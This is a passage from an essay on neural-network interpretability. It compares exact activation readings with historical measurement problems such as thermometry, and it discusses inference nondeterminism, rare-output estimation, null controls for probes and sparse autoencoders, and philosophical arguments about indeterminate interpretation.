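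Even a unique explanation would be of little use if no one could understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi picture two overlapping sets, the concepts a machine uses and the concepts people understand. People could learn some of the machine's other concepts with effort and a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if it matters to the machine's computation but people could never learn it. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand most of what is important for a network's behaviour or, in its strong form, all of it. They believe interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weaker form is true. They don't argue that it is true, and they leave others to define the class of intelligences it covers.

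The clock-arithmetic network gives slight grounds for optimism, because researchers did come to understand its method, though only in retrospect. However, the network was tiny, and people had long since mastered the mathematics of its task. The claim about access doesn't depend on whether a network has a single explanation that people can grasp. A reading can be exact either way, and its exactness alone changes which reasons for trust still matter.

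### What exact readings do to the old reasons for trust

Sensitivity is an instrument's ability to register a weak signal. Weber needed an extraordinarily sensitive instrument, but in a network an activation of 0.001 is as easy to read as one of 1,000. Resolution is the ability to tell neighbouring things apart. The wavelength of light limits the resolution of an ordinary microscope, whereas each number in a computer has its own memory address and can't blur into the next. Sensor noise is variation that the instrument adds to the result, and copying a number adds none.

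Nobody therefore needs a threshold, such as four standard deviations, to separate a raw activation from its background, or an average over many readings to find its true value. Most of the strategies that help to show the presence of a signal are unnecessary at this point. People can still make clerical errors, such as reading the wrong layer, and should check for them, as Weber should have checked his clocks. The strategies become relevant again when someone calculates a further result from the activations, such as a probe's output.

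Six groups' failure to find Weber's waves counted against his claim partly because they had built their own detectors. A researcher who reruns the same code on the same stored data, however, should get the same numbers to the last digit whether or not the conclusion is right. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) recorded activations from three language models and trained 864 probes on them for tasks such as recognising spam. Repeating all the training and testing on the stored activations reproduced all 7,776 results exactly. Khatri points out that this does not show how much a probe would change with a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training.

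An exact rerun is useful for checking that the published code produces the published numbers, but it also reproduces any mistake in the code. Rerunning Weber's faulty program on the four-day tape would have produced the same false coincidences.

To test a conclusion, researchers have to change something that should make no difference if the conclusion is right. What to change depends on the claim. If a probe has found how one network represents spam, a probe trained from another seed should mostly agree with it. If the probe detects spam in general, it should also work on messages from another source. A claim about language models as a class has to be tested on other models, including ones trained from different random starting weights.

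One drawback of studying exactly the same network is that researchers can accumulate many consistent results without learning whether any of them hold for another network. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah reports that everyone in his circle knows neuron 4c:447 of the image network InceptionV1 as a car detector. This shared knowledge lets researchers build on one another's work, but it concerns one set of weights. If someone retrained InceptionV1 from a different starting point, they would have no reason to expect a car detector at the same position.

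### How complete the record is

All of this assumes that people can in fact read everything. Take a language model with 80 layers, each of which passes on 8,192 numbers for every token, i.e. every word or part of a word. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the record is

80 × 8,192 × 1,000 = 655,360,000 numbers

or about 1.3 gigabytes at two bytes each. One such record fits easily on a phone. A million would take 1.3 petabytes, so researchers usually keep the layers they are interested in and discard the rest. This limit is practical, a matter of cost, and anyone who later wants the discarded numbers can run the network on the same text again.

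The calculation above also leaves out most of what the network computes. In attention, the step that combines information from different tokens, the network scores each token against itself and every earlier token. For 1,000 tokens, that makes 500,500 scores. If each of the 80 layers does this 64 times in parallel, the total is about 2.6 billion scores, or four times as many numbers as in the record. Fast code computes these scores in blocks and overwrites each block after using it, because moving the scores to and from main memory would take too long. Researchers can use slower code that keeps the scores, but it may add numbers in a different order, so its results may not exactly match those of the original run.

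The order of additions matters because computers round. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 down to 1,230, and adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,230 gives 1,238, which it rounds up to 1,240. The number formats used in practice also have limited precision, and a large network does billions of additions for every token.

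Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how rounding can lead a language model to answer the same question in different ways. The answers vary because a server processes several people's requests together as a batch, and the software splits up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The rounding in one person's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. A common theory was that the variation came from the processor's many cores, which may finish in a different order each time. But when the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times, the results were identical, and it found that the operations a language model normally uses to produce text are also repeatable.

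The lab asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the model set to always choose the most probable next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. When the lab used code that keeps the order of addition the same for any batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. This code was slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

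*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) gives the same diagnosis and explains that a difference in the last digit can change the text when two tokens have nearly equal scores. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), outputs can differ even when a model handles one request at a time, partly because of how parallel work is scheduled. This conflicts with the lab's account, perhaps only because people use different software.

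Khatri measured how much the activations moved when only the batch size changed. With a common 16-bit number format, activations at the end of the prompt moved by about 1% in two models and 0.5% in the third. With 32-bit numbers, almost all of these activations were identical to the last bit in the first two models, and those in the third moved by less than a millionth. The changes hardly affected the probes, with 0.076% of verdicts on the prompt differing between runs with different batch sizes or number formats.

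The probes were much less stable on text that the models had generated. By the twentieth new token, 12.9% of verdicts changed where the two runs had produced different text, compared with 0.15% where the text appeared to be the same. Across all cases, 2.76% of verdicts changed at that point, but the probes' overall accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points on average because gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

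These differences come from the runs themselves, since each recorded number is the one the computer produced in that run. In one of Khatri's settings, a model's activations grew larger than its number format allows, and the record accurately shows the failure, with only a marker for "not a number" from the middle layer on. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's remark about perfect reproducibility is true of the network as a mathematical function, and of software that fixes the order of every sum, but not of networks as companies usually run them. Rounding is unavoidable on a real computer, but engineers can remove the variation between runs if they accept slower code. Until they do, researchers should report the batch size and number format with their results, as Khatri recommends.

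A simpler obstacle for many people is that they don't have the network. Companies such as OpenAI keep the weights of their main models private, so outsiders see little more than the text. Outsiders also can't fix the conditions of a run. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time. The company supplies a "fingerprint" of the system to help users track such changes. *Beyond Reproducibility* suggests that an auditor could use this variation to infer, from repeated answers, what hardware a service uses or how heavily loaded it is. This is much closer to Weber's work, since the auditor must infer a hidden state from small differences in a signal. But this limit on access is a matter of permission, and it doesn't apply to the company's own researchers.

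Even those researchers may find that the network is only part of what they want to explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a language model, which gives probabilities for the next token, from the system that people use, which chooses a token and may also use tools or call other models. A feature inside the network may only point to a process elsewhere in the system. Engineers can record more of the system, but they can't record what happens inside every outside service it calls.

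### Reading any run and reading every run

With full access, researchers can read any run they choose. To establish that a network never does a certain thing, they would need to know about every run. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the number of possible inputs of just ten tokens is

100,000¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰

which is roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. At a billion runs a second, trying them all would take more than 10²³ times the age of the universe.

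Most of these inputs are gibberish, so researchers sample the inputs they expect. That is enough to find common behaviour. But if a network produces some output for one input in a billion, a researcher who samples a million inputs has a 99.9% chance of never seeing it. Such outputs still matter, because a change in how people use a model can make them much more likely.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared ways of estimating how likely small language models are to produce a rare output on a precisely defined set of inputs. One method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the output and then corrects the estimate for the bias this search introduces. Another method, extrapolation, records ordinary runs, fits a probability distribution to the scores the model gives to each token, and extends it to scores extreme enough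 to produce the output. Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both were better than plain sampling.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports less favourable results for searching. For outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, the searches often found no input that produced the output, and so gave an estimate of zero. The paper also describes an existing way to get more out of recorded activations. Researchers split each activation into a part that points towards the rare output and a remainder, then combine every such part with every remainder. This turns 1,000 recorded activations into a million candidates, some more extreme than any that were recorded. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently. If they don't, some candidates may be states that no input would produce, and the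 estimate may be wrong even though the recorded activations are exact.

Better recording devices and cheaper storage will not remove this limit, though it might also be called practical because the number of inputs is finite. One extra token raises that number to 10⁵⁵. Even in principle, a list of separate runs cannot support a claim about all the others without some further reason to think that the others are similar. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this point about explanations that rely on a network's behaviour alone, which must either leave out large regions of possible inputs or lump many inputs together. The same is true of a collection of activations, however exact each one is.

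People can know things about cases they have never checked. A child can know that the sum of two even numbers is always even, because one reason covers every pair. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising method, which uses an explanation of how a network works to prove something about its performance on all inputs with less work than trying each one. Such a proof depends on understanding that exact readings don't supply. Without that understanding, someone who has every number from a million runs can be certain about those runs but has only statistical evidence about any others.

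## The view that detection has only moved, from signals to features

Anyone who knows the history of instruments may doubt that neural networks reverse anything. Long before computers, some instruments gave readings that nobody disputed but nobody could interpret. Researchers can read a network's activations directly, but they still have to detect its features by inferring them from the activations, using a method that can go wrong. On this view, exact access leaves the problem of telling a real finding from an artifact, which now arises one step later, when someone calculates a result from the readings.

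### The height of the column and the temperature of the water

The thermometer is a well-documented case of a reading that was easy to take but uncertain in meaning. The philosopher Hasok Chang told its history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), which Granados Mateo (2026) summarises in *How scientists made temperature measurable*. To make a thermometer, someone marked where the liquid stood in freezing water and in boiling water, then divided the distance into equal degrees. Anyone could then read the height of the column.

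Even the fixed points on a thermometer were hard to establish. In 1776 the Royal Society set up a committee on thermometers because the boiling point marked on the best ones varied by several degrees Fahrenheit. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air, and then heated the water to 112.2 °C before it boiled explosively. Scientists eventually got a more reliable mark from steam at a fixed pressure than from boiling water.

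Thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed between the marks. According to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, when a mercury thermometer reads 50 °C, an alcohol one reads 44 °C and a water one reads 26 °C. Evenly spaced degrees are correct only if the liquid expands by the same amount for every equal rise in temperature, which can be true of at most one of the three.

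Chang calls this difficulty the problem of nomic measurement, "nomic" meaning that the measurement depends on a law. People can't directly observe the quantity they want to know, X, which here is the temperature. They infer it from a quantity they can observe, Y, the height of the column, so they need a law X = f(Y). To test f by experiment, they would have to compare values of Y with values of X, but they can't get values of X without a thermometer they already trust.

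De Luc tried to check thermometers against temperatures he had calculated. He reasoned that mixing equal amounts of water at 0 °C and 100 °C must give water at 50 °C. He mixed water in many proportions and compared the calculated temperatures with the readings of various thermometers. On his scale, water boiled at 80 degrees. In a mixture he had calculated to be at 40 degrees, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so he chose mercury. This test didn't assume that mercury was accurate, but it did assume that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. The chemist John Dalton objected that nobody had established this. Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler.

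In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, since the same thing can't have two temperatures at once. Mercury thermometers failed this test of "comparability" at high temperatures. Where an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354 °C and one made of crystal read 360.5 °C. Two air thermometers that Regnault had filled to different densities differed by at most 0.3 °C, up to about 340 °C. This gave Regnault a reason to reject mercury thermometers without relying on any theory of heat, though it did not prove the air thermometer right, since all air thermometers might share an error.

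Regnault used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometer to measure the temperature of the air in its thin connecting tubes. The tubes held very little air, and mercury thermometers hardly disagree at moderate temperatures, so any resulting error would have been small and the method was less inconsistent than it sounds.

Chang calls this way of working epistemic iteration. People start from an inherited standard that they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the new standard to correct the old. When Henry Cavendish designed an experiment to find the freezing point of mercury, he had to assume that mercury keeps contracting regularly down to that point. Claude Pouillet later compared an air thermometer, an electrical one and several filled with alcohol, and their readings converged on about −40 °C. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature by the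 theory of heat engines, revised the definition after James Joule's work on energy, and helped to connect it with real gas thermometers. Nobody ever proved the starting point, but Chang holds that the success of the corrections it made possible justified it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes an instrument's indication, such as the height of the column in a thermometer, from the measurement outcome, which is a claim about the object. Inferring the outcome from the indication requires assumptions about the object, the instrument and their surroundings. Chang and Barwich (2015) argue in *Sensory Measurements* that tests of people's sense of smell raise the same difficulty, and that people deal with it through iteration in every kind of measurement. An activation of (3,1) is likewise an indication, and "strongly French and slightly formal" is an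 outcome inferred from it, just as "50 °C" is inferred from the height of the column.

Exact readings of uncertain meaning are therefore not new, but networks differ from thermometers in two ways. First, the height of a thermometer's column indicates a separate fact, the temperature of the water, whereas an activation is already a fact about the network, and it isn't obvious that it indicates anything else. Second, the people who argued about thermometers could feel the difference between hot and cold, and they agreed that they were looking for a single quantity. Researchers have no such rough sense of a network's features, and they don't know how many to look for.

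### A dead salmon and an untrained network

The other half of the case for continuity is that researchers can detect features that aren't there. The best-known warning about this error comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) describe putting a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showing it photographs of people in social situations, and asking it what emotion each person was feeling.

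The scanner measures a signal in each small block of space, or voxel, that normally depends on blood oxygen. For each of 8,064 voxels, Bennett and colleagues compared the signal during a photograph with the signal during rest. They counted a voxel as active if chance alone would produce such a large difference less than once in 1,000 times. Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. At that threshold, about eight should pass by chance. Neighbouring voxels also share much of their noise, so false positives tend to clump together and can look like a brain region.

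Researchers can prevent this by correcting for multiple comparisons, which means making the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive at 5% across 8,064 voxels, the threshold for each voxel would be about six in a million. Bennett and colleagues used two less strict methods, one that limits the chance of getting any false positives and one that limits the share of false positives among the results. Neither method left any active voxels, even when they relaxed the limit to 25%.

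All the major brain-imaging software could make such corrections, but many researchers didn't use them. In a journal article on the same experiment, Bennett, Baird and colleagues found that 193 of 260 papers in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* used corrections, as did nine of 42 researchers at one conference poster session.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced a similar result with a neural network. They replaced the learned weights of BERT, a language model, with random ones, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions in which the activations varied were significantly correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences outside its training set.

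Some of those correlations may be luck, since anyone who checks enough directions will find a few. But luck doesn't easily explain a probe that works on new sentences. The photographs had no effect on the dead salmon's brain, whereas a random network does process the reviews. Suppose its random weights turn "dull" into (2,−1) and "superb" into (−1,3). Each word enters the network as the same numbers every time, so a probe can learn that reviews with activations near (2,−1) tend to be negative. The activations do contain information about sentiment, but it comes from the words, not from anything the network has learned.

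### Sparse autoencoders on networks that never learned

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of each model they used from Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. The first version was the trained model, and the second was the same model before training. The third and fourth had random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, but the fourth kept the learned word vectors, the lists of numbers with which words enter the network. The fifth kept all its trained weights but received fresh random numbers in place of every word, so a repeated word had different numbers each time.

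To score an autoencoder, they picked 100 of its entries at random. For each entry, another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read passages that made the entry large and wrote a short description of what the passages had in common. Llama then received passages with some words marked and judged from the description whether the marked words had activated the entry. A perfect score is 1 and guessing gives 0.5. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the version with fresh noise scored close to 0.5.

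Heap and colleagues suggest a reason, which follows from treating an activation vector h as a sum of feature directions w, each multiplied by its strength f. If the next layer multiplies h by a matrix M of random weights, the result is

Mh = f₁(Mw₁) + f₂(Mw₂) + … + f_d(Mw_d)

A random layer changes the directions but not the strengths f, so a feature that was rare before is still rare. Text consists largely of rare things, because most words are absent from most sentences. A sparse autoencoder can therefore find rare, describable entries after the random layer as it could before. A real layer also applies a rule such as replacing negative values with zero, but in small tests on artificial data this did not destroy the pattern and may have sharpened it.

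Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different words. Entries in the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range, especially in later layers, where one would expect more abstract features. The automatic scores did not reflect this difference, since a description such as "the word *bank*" is easy to write and to check.

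Other comparisons did separate trained from random networks. The scores differed more in the smallest Pythia models, and an earlier study of one-layer networks had also found a clear gap. Autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess games than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suspect that language is unusual because its meaningful concepts are rare. A useful idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may come up often. Their result is therefore about certain scores applied to certain models, and they do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained networks.

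A stronger check leaves the language model unchanged and randomises parts of the autoencoder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did this mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and autoencoders with 73,728 entries. In one version, the directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could move at most about 37 degrees from where they started. In a third, the directions could change freely, but the weights that determine which inputs activate each entry stayed random.

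These restricted autoencoders scored close to ordinary ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for automatic descriptions and 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting a concept, such as the topic of a news story, from the single best entry. For edits, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. A good edit changes one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and leaves others alone, such as the language spoken there. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the concept result to the number of entries. With tens of thousands to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance, the same problem as in the salmon study but with nine times as many candidates.

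However, 37 degrees is a lot of freedom. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, like the one used here, two random directions are almost always within a few degrees of a right angle. A direction that starts at a right angle to a real feature and turns 37 degrees towards it ends up 53 degrees away, far closer than chance would bring it. When the directions could not move at all, the results were clearly worse. At one setting, an ordinary autoencoder accounted for 85% of the variation in the activations, the one with 37 degrees of freedom for 79%, and the one with fixed directions for 58%. Scores for edits fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Training the directions does help, and Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the usual scores, not of sparse autoencoders in general. But if a score hardly drops when someone severely limits what the autoencoder can learn, a high score is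 poor evidence that it has learned the network's features.

Researchers can also miss features that are there. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, and tried four types of autoencoder on them. Three types explained about 71% of the variation but found between 7% and 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth found 43% of the directions.

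### Ranking a result among random networks

A null control means running the same method on a system that lacks what the researcher is looking for. Méloux and colleagues turn this into a statistical test. The researcher first chooses a score, such as a probe's accuracy on new sentences, and finds it for the trained network. Next, the researcher gives the same network new random weights, trains a new probe on it, records the score, and repeats this B times with different random weights. If k of the random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

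p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

The formula adds 1 because the trained network is one of the B + 1 networks in the ranking. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be just another random draw and would come first with probability 1/(B + 1), which is the smallest possible p-value. With 20 random networks, the minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all 20 to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. If even one random network does as well, the p-value is 2/21, or about 0.095. With 100 random networks, the minimum is about 0.0099.

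Méloux and colleagues applied the test to BERT with 100 random networks and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, this means that for every layer at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one, though the trained network's advantage grew towards the later layers.

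Méloux and colleagues got a different result for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. The middle layers of the trained network beat the random ones, but the other layers did not. The researchers warn against concluding that the other layers contain no information about parts of speech. The test measures what the trained network adds to the information that survives a pass through random layers. Much of the information about parts of speech does survive, because it comes with the words themselves. For example, "the" is always an article.

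A third experiment examined the claim that language models contain a map of the world. Probes on a small Pythia model predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the learned word vectors and randomised everything after them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and after the random layers the figure fell to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and were ahead by about 25 standard deviations at the end. The later layers therefore add to the map, but a good part of it is in the word vectors. The model learned those too, and randomising them in the control would have attributed their contribution to the model.

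Anyone who runs the test many times needs to correct for that as well. BERT has 12 layers. If a researcher tests each at 5% and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

Layers in the same network are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower. The Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of at most 0.05/12 for each layer, which the test can't produce with fewer than 239 random networks. For an autoencoder with 73,728 entries, the same correction would require about 1.5 million. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one processor to train each autoencoder, so training 1.5 million would take the processor roughly 2,000 years.

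It takes less work to record the best score among all the entries for each of 20 random networks, and accept only those entries of the trained network that beat all 20 scores. The chance of accepting even one entry by luck is then about 5%, however many entries there are. But this works only with a suitable score. Many entries in Heap and colleagues' random networks responded to a single word and were easy to describe, so it would be hard for an abstract feature to beat them on ease of description.

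Corrections of this kind do not help a researcher who selects and scores a finding on the same data. Bennett and colleagues give the example of choosing voxels because they correlate strongly with a task, then reporting how strongly they correlate. The voxels were chosen partly because noise raised their correlation, so the reported figure is too high. The remedy is to select on one half of the data and score on the other.

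### What each null control rules out

Random weights are only one possible control. Méloux and colleagues list several others and ask researchers to report which they used, because a finding can pass one control and fail another.

| Control | What stays the same | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and all its activations | A probe so flexible that it can fit any labels |
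| All weights random | The network's design and its inputs | Information that the text supplies and random layers pass on |
| Random weights after learned word vectors | The word vectors as well | Information that the word vectors already contain |
| One block reset | Everything the network learned outside that block | A finding that does not depend on what the block learned |
| Rotated activations | The lengths of the activation vectors and the angles between them | A pattern that any choice of axes would show |
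| Random parts in the autoencoder | The trained network | A score that comes from the autoencoder's size and flexibility |

Shuffling the labels is an easy control, but it would not have caught the problem with the film reviews. When someone assigns "positive" and "negative" to the reviews at random, a probe has nothing to learn, and its accuracy on new sentences falls to chance. A probe on a BERT with random weights scores well above chance on the real labels, because the words carry information about them. Shuffling therefore shows that a probe has found information, but only a control with random weights can show whether the network had to be trained for the information to be there.

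Resetting a single block (one or a few neighbouring layers) to random weights is a more local test. If the fifth block identifies parts of speech, a probe for them on its output should do worse after the reset. A drop in probe accuracy at later blocks is harder to interpret, because those blocks now receive input unlike anything they received in training and may fail for that reason alone.

A rotation turns all the activation vectors together, preserving their lengths and the angles between them. With two neurons, turning (3,1) by 45 degrees gives about (1.41, 2.83), which has the same length. A linear probe works equally well after a rotation, because its direction can be rotated to match. Rotation is therefore useless as a control for such a probe, but it is a good control for claims about single neurons. If a neuron responds only to dogs, and rotated axes almost never respond so cleanly,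 the network has probably aligned something with that neuron. If rotated axes often respond as cleanly, the neuron is not special.

Several of these controls take no more than one extra run of the network, and none requires retraining a language model. Complete access does make false detections easier to expose than in neuroscience, where researchers can't give a brain random connections and scan it again.

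### What passing the test leaves open

People who believe that access has reversed the instrument problem can accept all these findings. If an entry responds to French text and scores higher than every random network, that is good evidence that the entry depends on training. But "French", "a Romance language" and "text with accented letters" may pick out the same sentences in the researcher's sample, and then all three descriptions get the same score and p-value. Testing another 1,000 random networks could lower the p-value but would not favour any of the descriptions. With the salmon, the statistical correction settled the question, which was only whether there was any brain activity to explain.

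Failing the test doesn't show that a feature is meaningless, either. A probe may read sentiment equally accurately from a trained BERT and from one with random weights. Yet later layers of the trained network may use that information to predict missing words, as BERT was trained to do, while the random network was never trained to use it for anything.

Heap and colleagues raise the possibility that the autoencoders described the random networks correctly. Random networks preserve the structure of their input, which is a simple kind of computation, and the autoencoders may have captured it. If so, the mistake is to attribute that computation to training. A random network is then a poor match for a dead salmon, because the salmon had no response to describe.

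Méloux and colleagues consider eliminating dead salmons "a very low bar". They see the deeper problem as identifiability, since the records may fit several explanations equally well, and they note that methods that intervene on a network can also produce explanations of random networks. The continuity view is right that researchers have to rule out artifacts again when they move from activations to features. But it goes too far in saying that detection has only moved, because a feature can pass every control in the table and still have no agreed meaning.

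Its defenders can fairly point to the history of the thermometer. Regnault's test eliminated thermometers that could not all be right before there was a theory of what temperature is. Null controls might help in a similar way. Heap and colleagues used random networks to expose a fault in the usual scores, which led them to measure how many different words activate an entry. They admit that this measure is only a rough guide to how abstract a feature is, but others can improve on it, as Regnault improved on De Luc.

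Such corrections may not converge. Regnault could reject mercury only because he assumed that a thing has one temperature at a time, which Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can prove. Regnault was also lucky, according to the NYU notes, because his test could not have chosen between several types of thermometer if each had been perfectly consistent but they had disagreed with one another. Two autoencoders could likewise each beat every null control and still divide the same activations differently, and nobody has shown that only one of them can be right.

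## The view that complete data allow more than one correct reading

When two autoencoders disagree, one may be wrong in a way nobody has noticed. Both may also be right, because even a complete record can allow more than one correct reading. Philosophers debated this possibility long before neural networks existed, usually with people as examples.

### Leibniz's mill and Quine's rabbit

In 1714 Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a machine that could think, sense and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk into it as into a windmill. The visitor would find "only parts pushing one another" and nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception belongs to a simple substance and not to anything made of parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind*, this is his most famous argument against materialism. Duncan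 writes in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism* that it is unclear how the argument works.

The visitor to Leibniz's mill can see every part, much as a researcher can with a neural network. But someone walking through an enlarged 6502 chip would see only switches, though the chip contains an adder. The visitor to the mill may likewise not know how to describe what the parts do together. Leibniz's example therefore shows at most that seeing all the parts is not enough to understand them. Showing that several descriptions would fit the parts equally well takes another argument, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave one about language.

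The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains Quine's example. A translator meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past, and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator writes down "rabbit" and tests the guess by pointing at other things and asking "Gavagai?" The speaker says yes to rabbits and no to an owl. But a second translator, who wrote down "undetached part of a rabbit", gets the same answers, because wherever there is a rabbit there is an undetached part of one.

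A linguist could test the translations by pointing at the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. Quine replied that this assumes a translation of "is the same as". If the speaker's phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", a yes fits the second translation too. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen the test, while Quine's defenders hold that a translator can always find another adjustment. The two exact divisions of the activation (3,1) depend on a similar adjustment, because adjusting the strength of one direction can compensate for changing the other direction.

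### Karl, with all the physical facts

Quine's translator has only the speaker's behaviour to go on. Quine thought that nothing else was relevant to meaning, but someone who disagrees may hope that looking inside the speaker's head would settle what the speaker means. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, therefore supposed that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including the masses and charges of his particles, his history, and what would happen to him in other circumstances. Lewis asked what follows about Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. His question was "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how we could discover them in practice.

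Karl's movements alone don't settle what he believes and wants. If his arm goes up, he may believe that a taxi is coming and want to ride in it, or believe that a wasp is coming and want to drive it away. Lewis proposed six principles to narrow the possibilities. Karl's beliefs and desires should be roughly what someone with his history ought to have, and they should give him good reasons for what he does. He should normally try to speak truthfully. The meanings of his sentences should follow from a finite and preferably simple set of rules. His beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, and they should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

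Lewis accepted that this would leave some questions open. Two grammars could agree on when each of Karl's sentences is true but assign different meanings to the words, as in the rabbit example. If no interpretation satisfied all six principles perfectly, several compromises might be equally good, and Lewis thought the confused desires of a compulsive thief might be such a case. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could both fit perfectly and still disagree about what Karl believes or wants. If someone proved they could, he wrote, that would show we had not yet found all the principles.

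Lewis was right to call this a credo, because he would have taken any counterexample as a sign of a missing principle. It is easier to defend as advice that someone with two good readings of a network should look for another test before accepting both.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, changed his mind about which facts matter to interpretation. Suppose a certain hardware state in one model of calculator stores the number 6099241494 in register 17, but plays a different role in one defective unit. Lewis held that the state still stands for that number in the defective unit, because that is the best interpretation of calculators of that model in general. Even a complete record of one unit might therefore not be enough to interpret it. He added that if equally good interpretations of Karl's whole kind conflict, Karl's beliefs are to that extent indeterminate. It is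 not obvious what a network's kind would be. It might include only exact copies, or also networks trained in the same way from other starting weights.

### Can a rock run a program?

Other philosophers have doubted whether the physical facts determine which program a system is running. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system, such as a rock, implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a list of states and rules for which state comes next. Shagrir, a philosopher of computation, compares this to John Searle's claim that the wall behind him implements WordStar, a word processor.

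Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through Putnam's argument for a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. Radiation and other outside influences ensure that a rock is never in exactly the same total state twice. Take seven minutes of its existence, call the seven stages s₁ to s₇, and define two states of the rock:

a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇

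b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

The rock then passes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the machine passes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The same method works for any machine of this type. If this were all it took to run a program, saying that a network adds numbers would be uninformative, because a rock would add them too.

Chalmers replies that the rock has matched only a single run. A system implements a machine only if it would also have followed the machine's rules in situations that did not arise. If the machine has a rule that C leads to D, the rock must have a state that corresponds to C and would lead to one that corresponds to D, even if C never came up. The change from a to b must also be reliable, but the rock might have gone into some other state if its surroundings had been slightly different.

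He then shows that this requirement is still too weak. Suppose that the rock contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. Each setting of the dial can stand for a different starting state, so the rock now implements every machine that takes no input. A system implements a machine with inputs if it has the right outputs, a dial and a memory of all the inputs so far. By this standard, a device that always outputs zero could implement a program that works out whether a number is prime and then outputs zero in either case. Chalmers therefore also requires the machine's state to have several parts. Each must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and these physical parts must be able to vary independently and affect one another as the program specifies. Very few physical systems would meet this requirement for a complex program.

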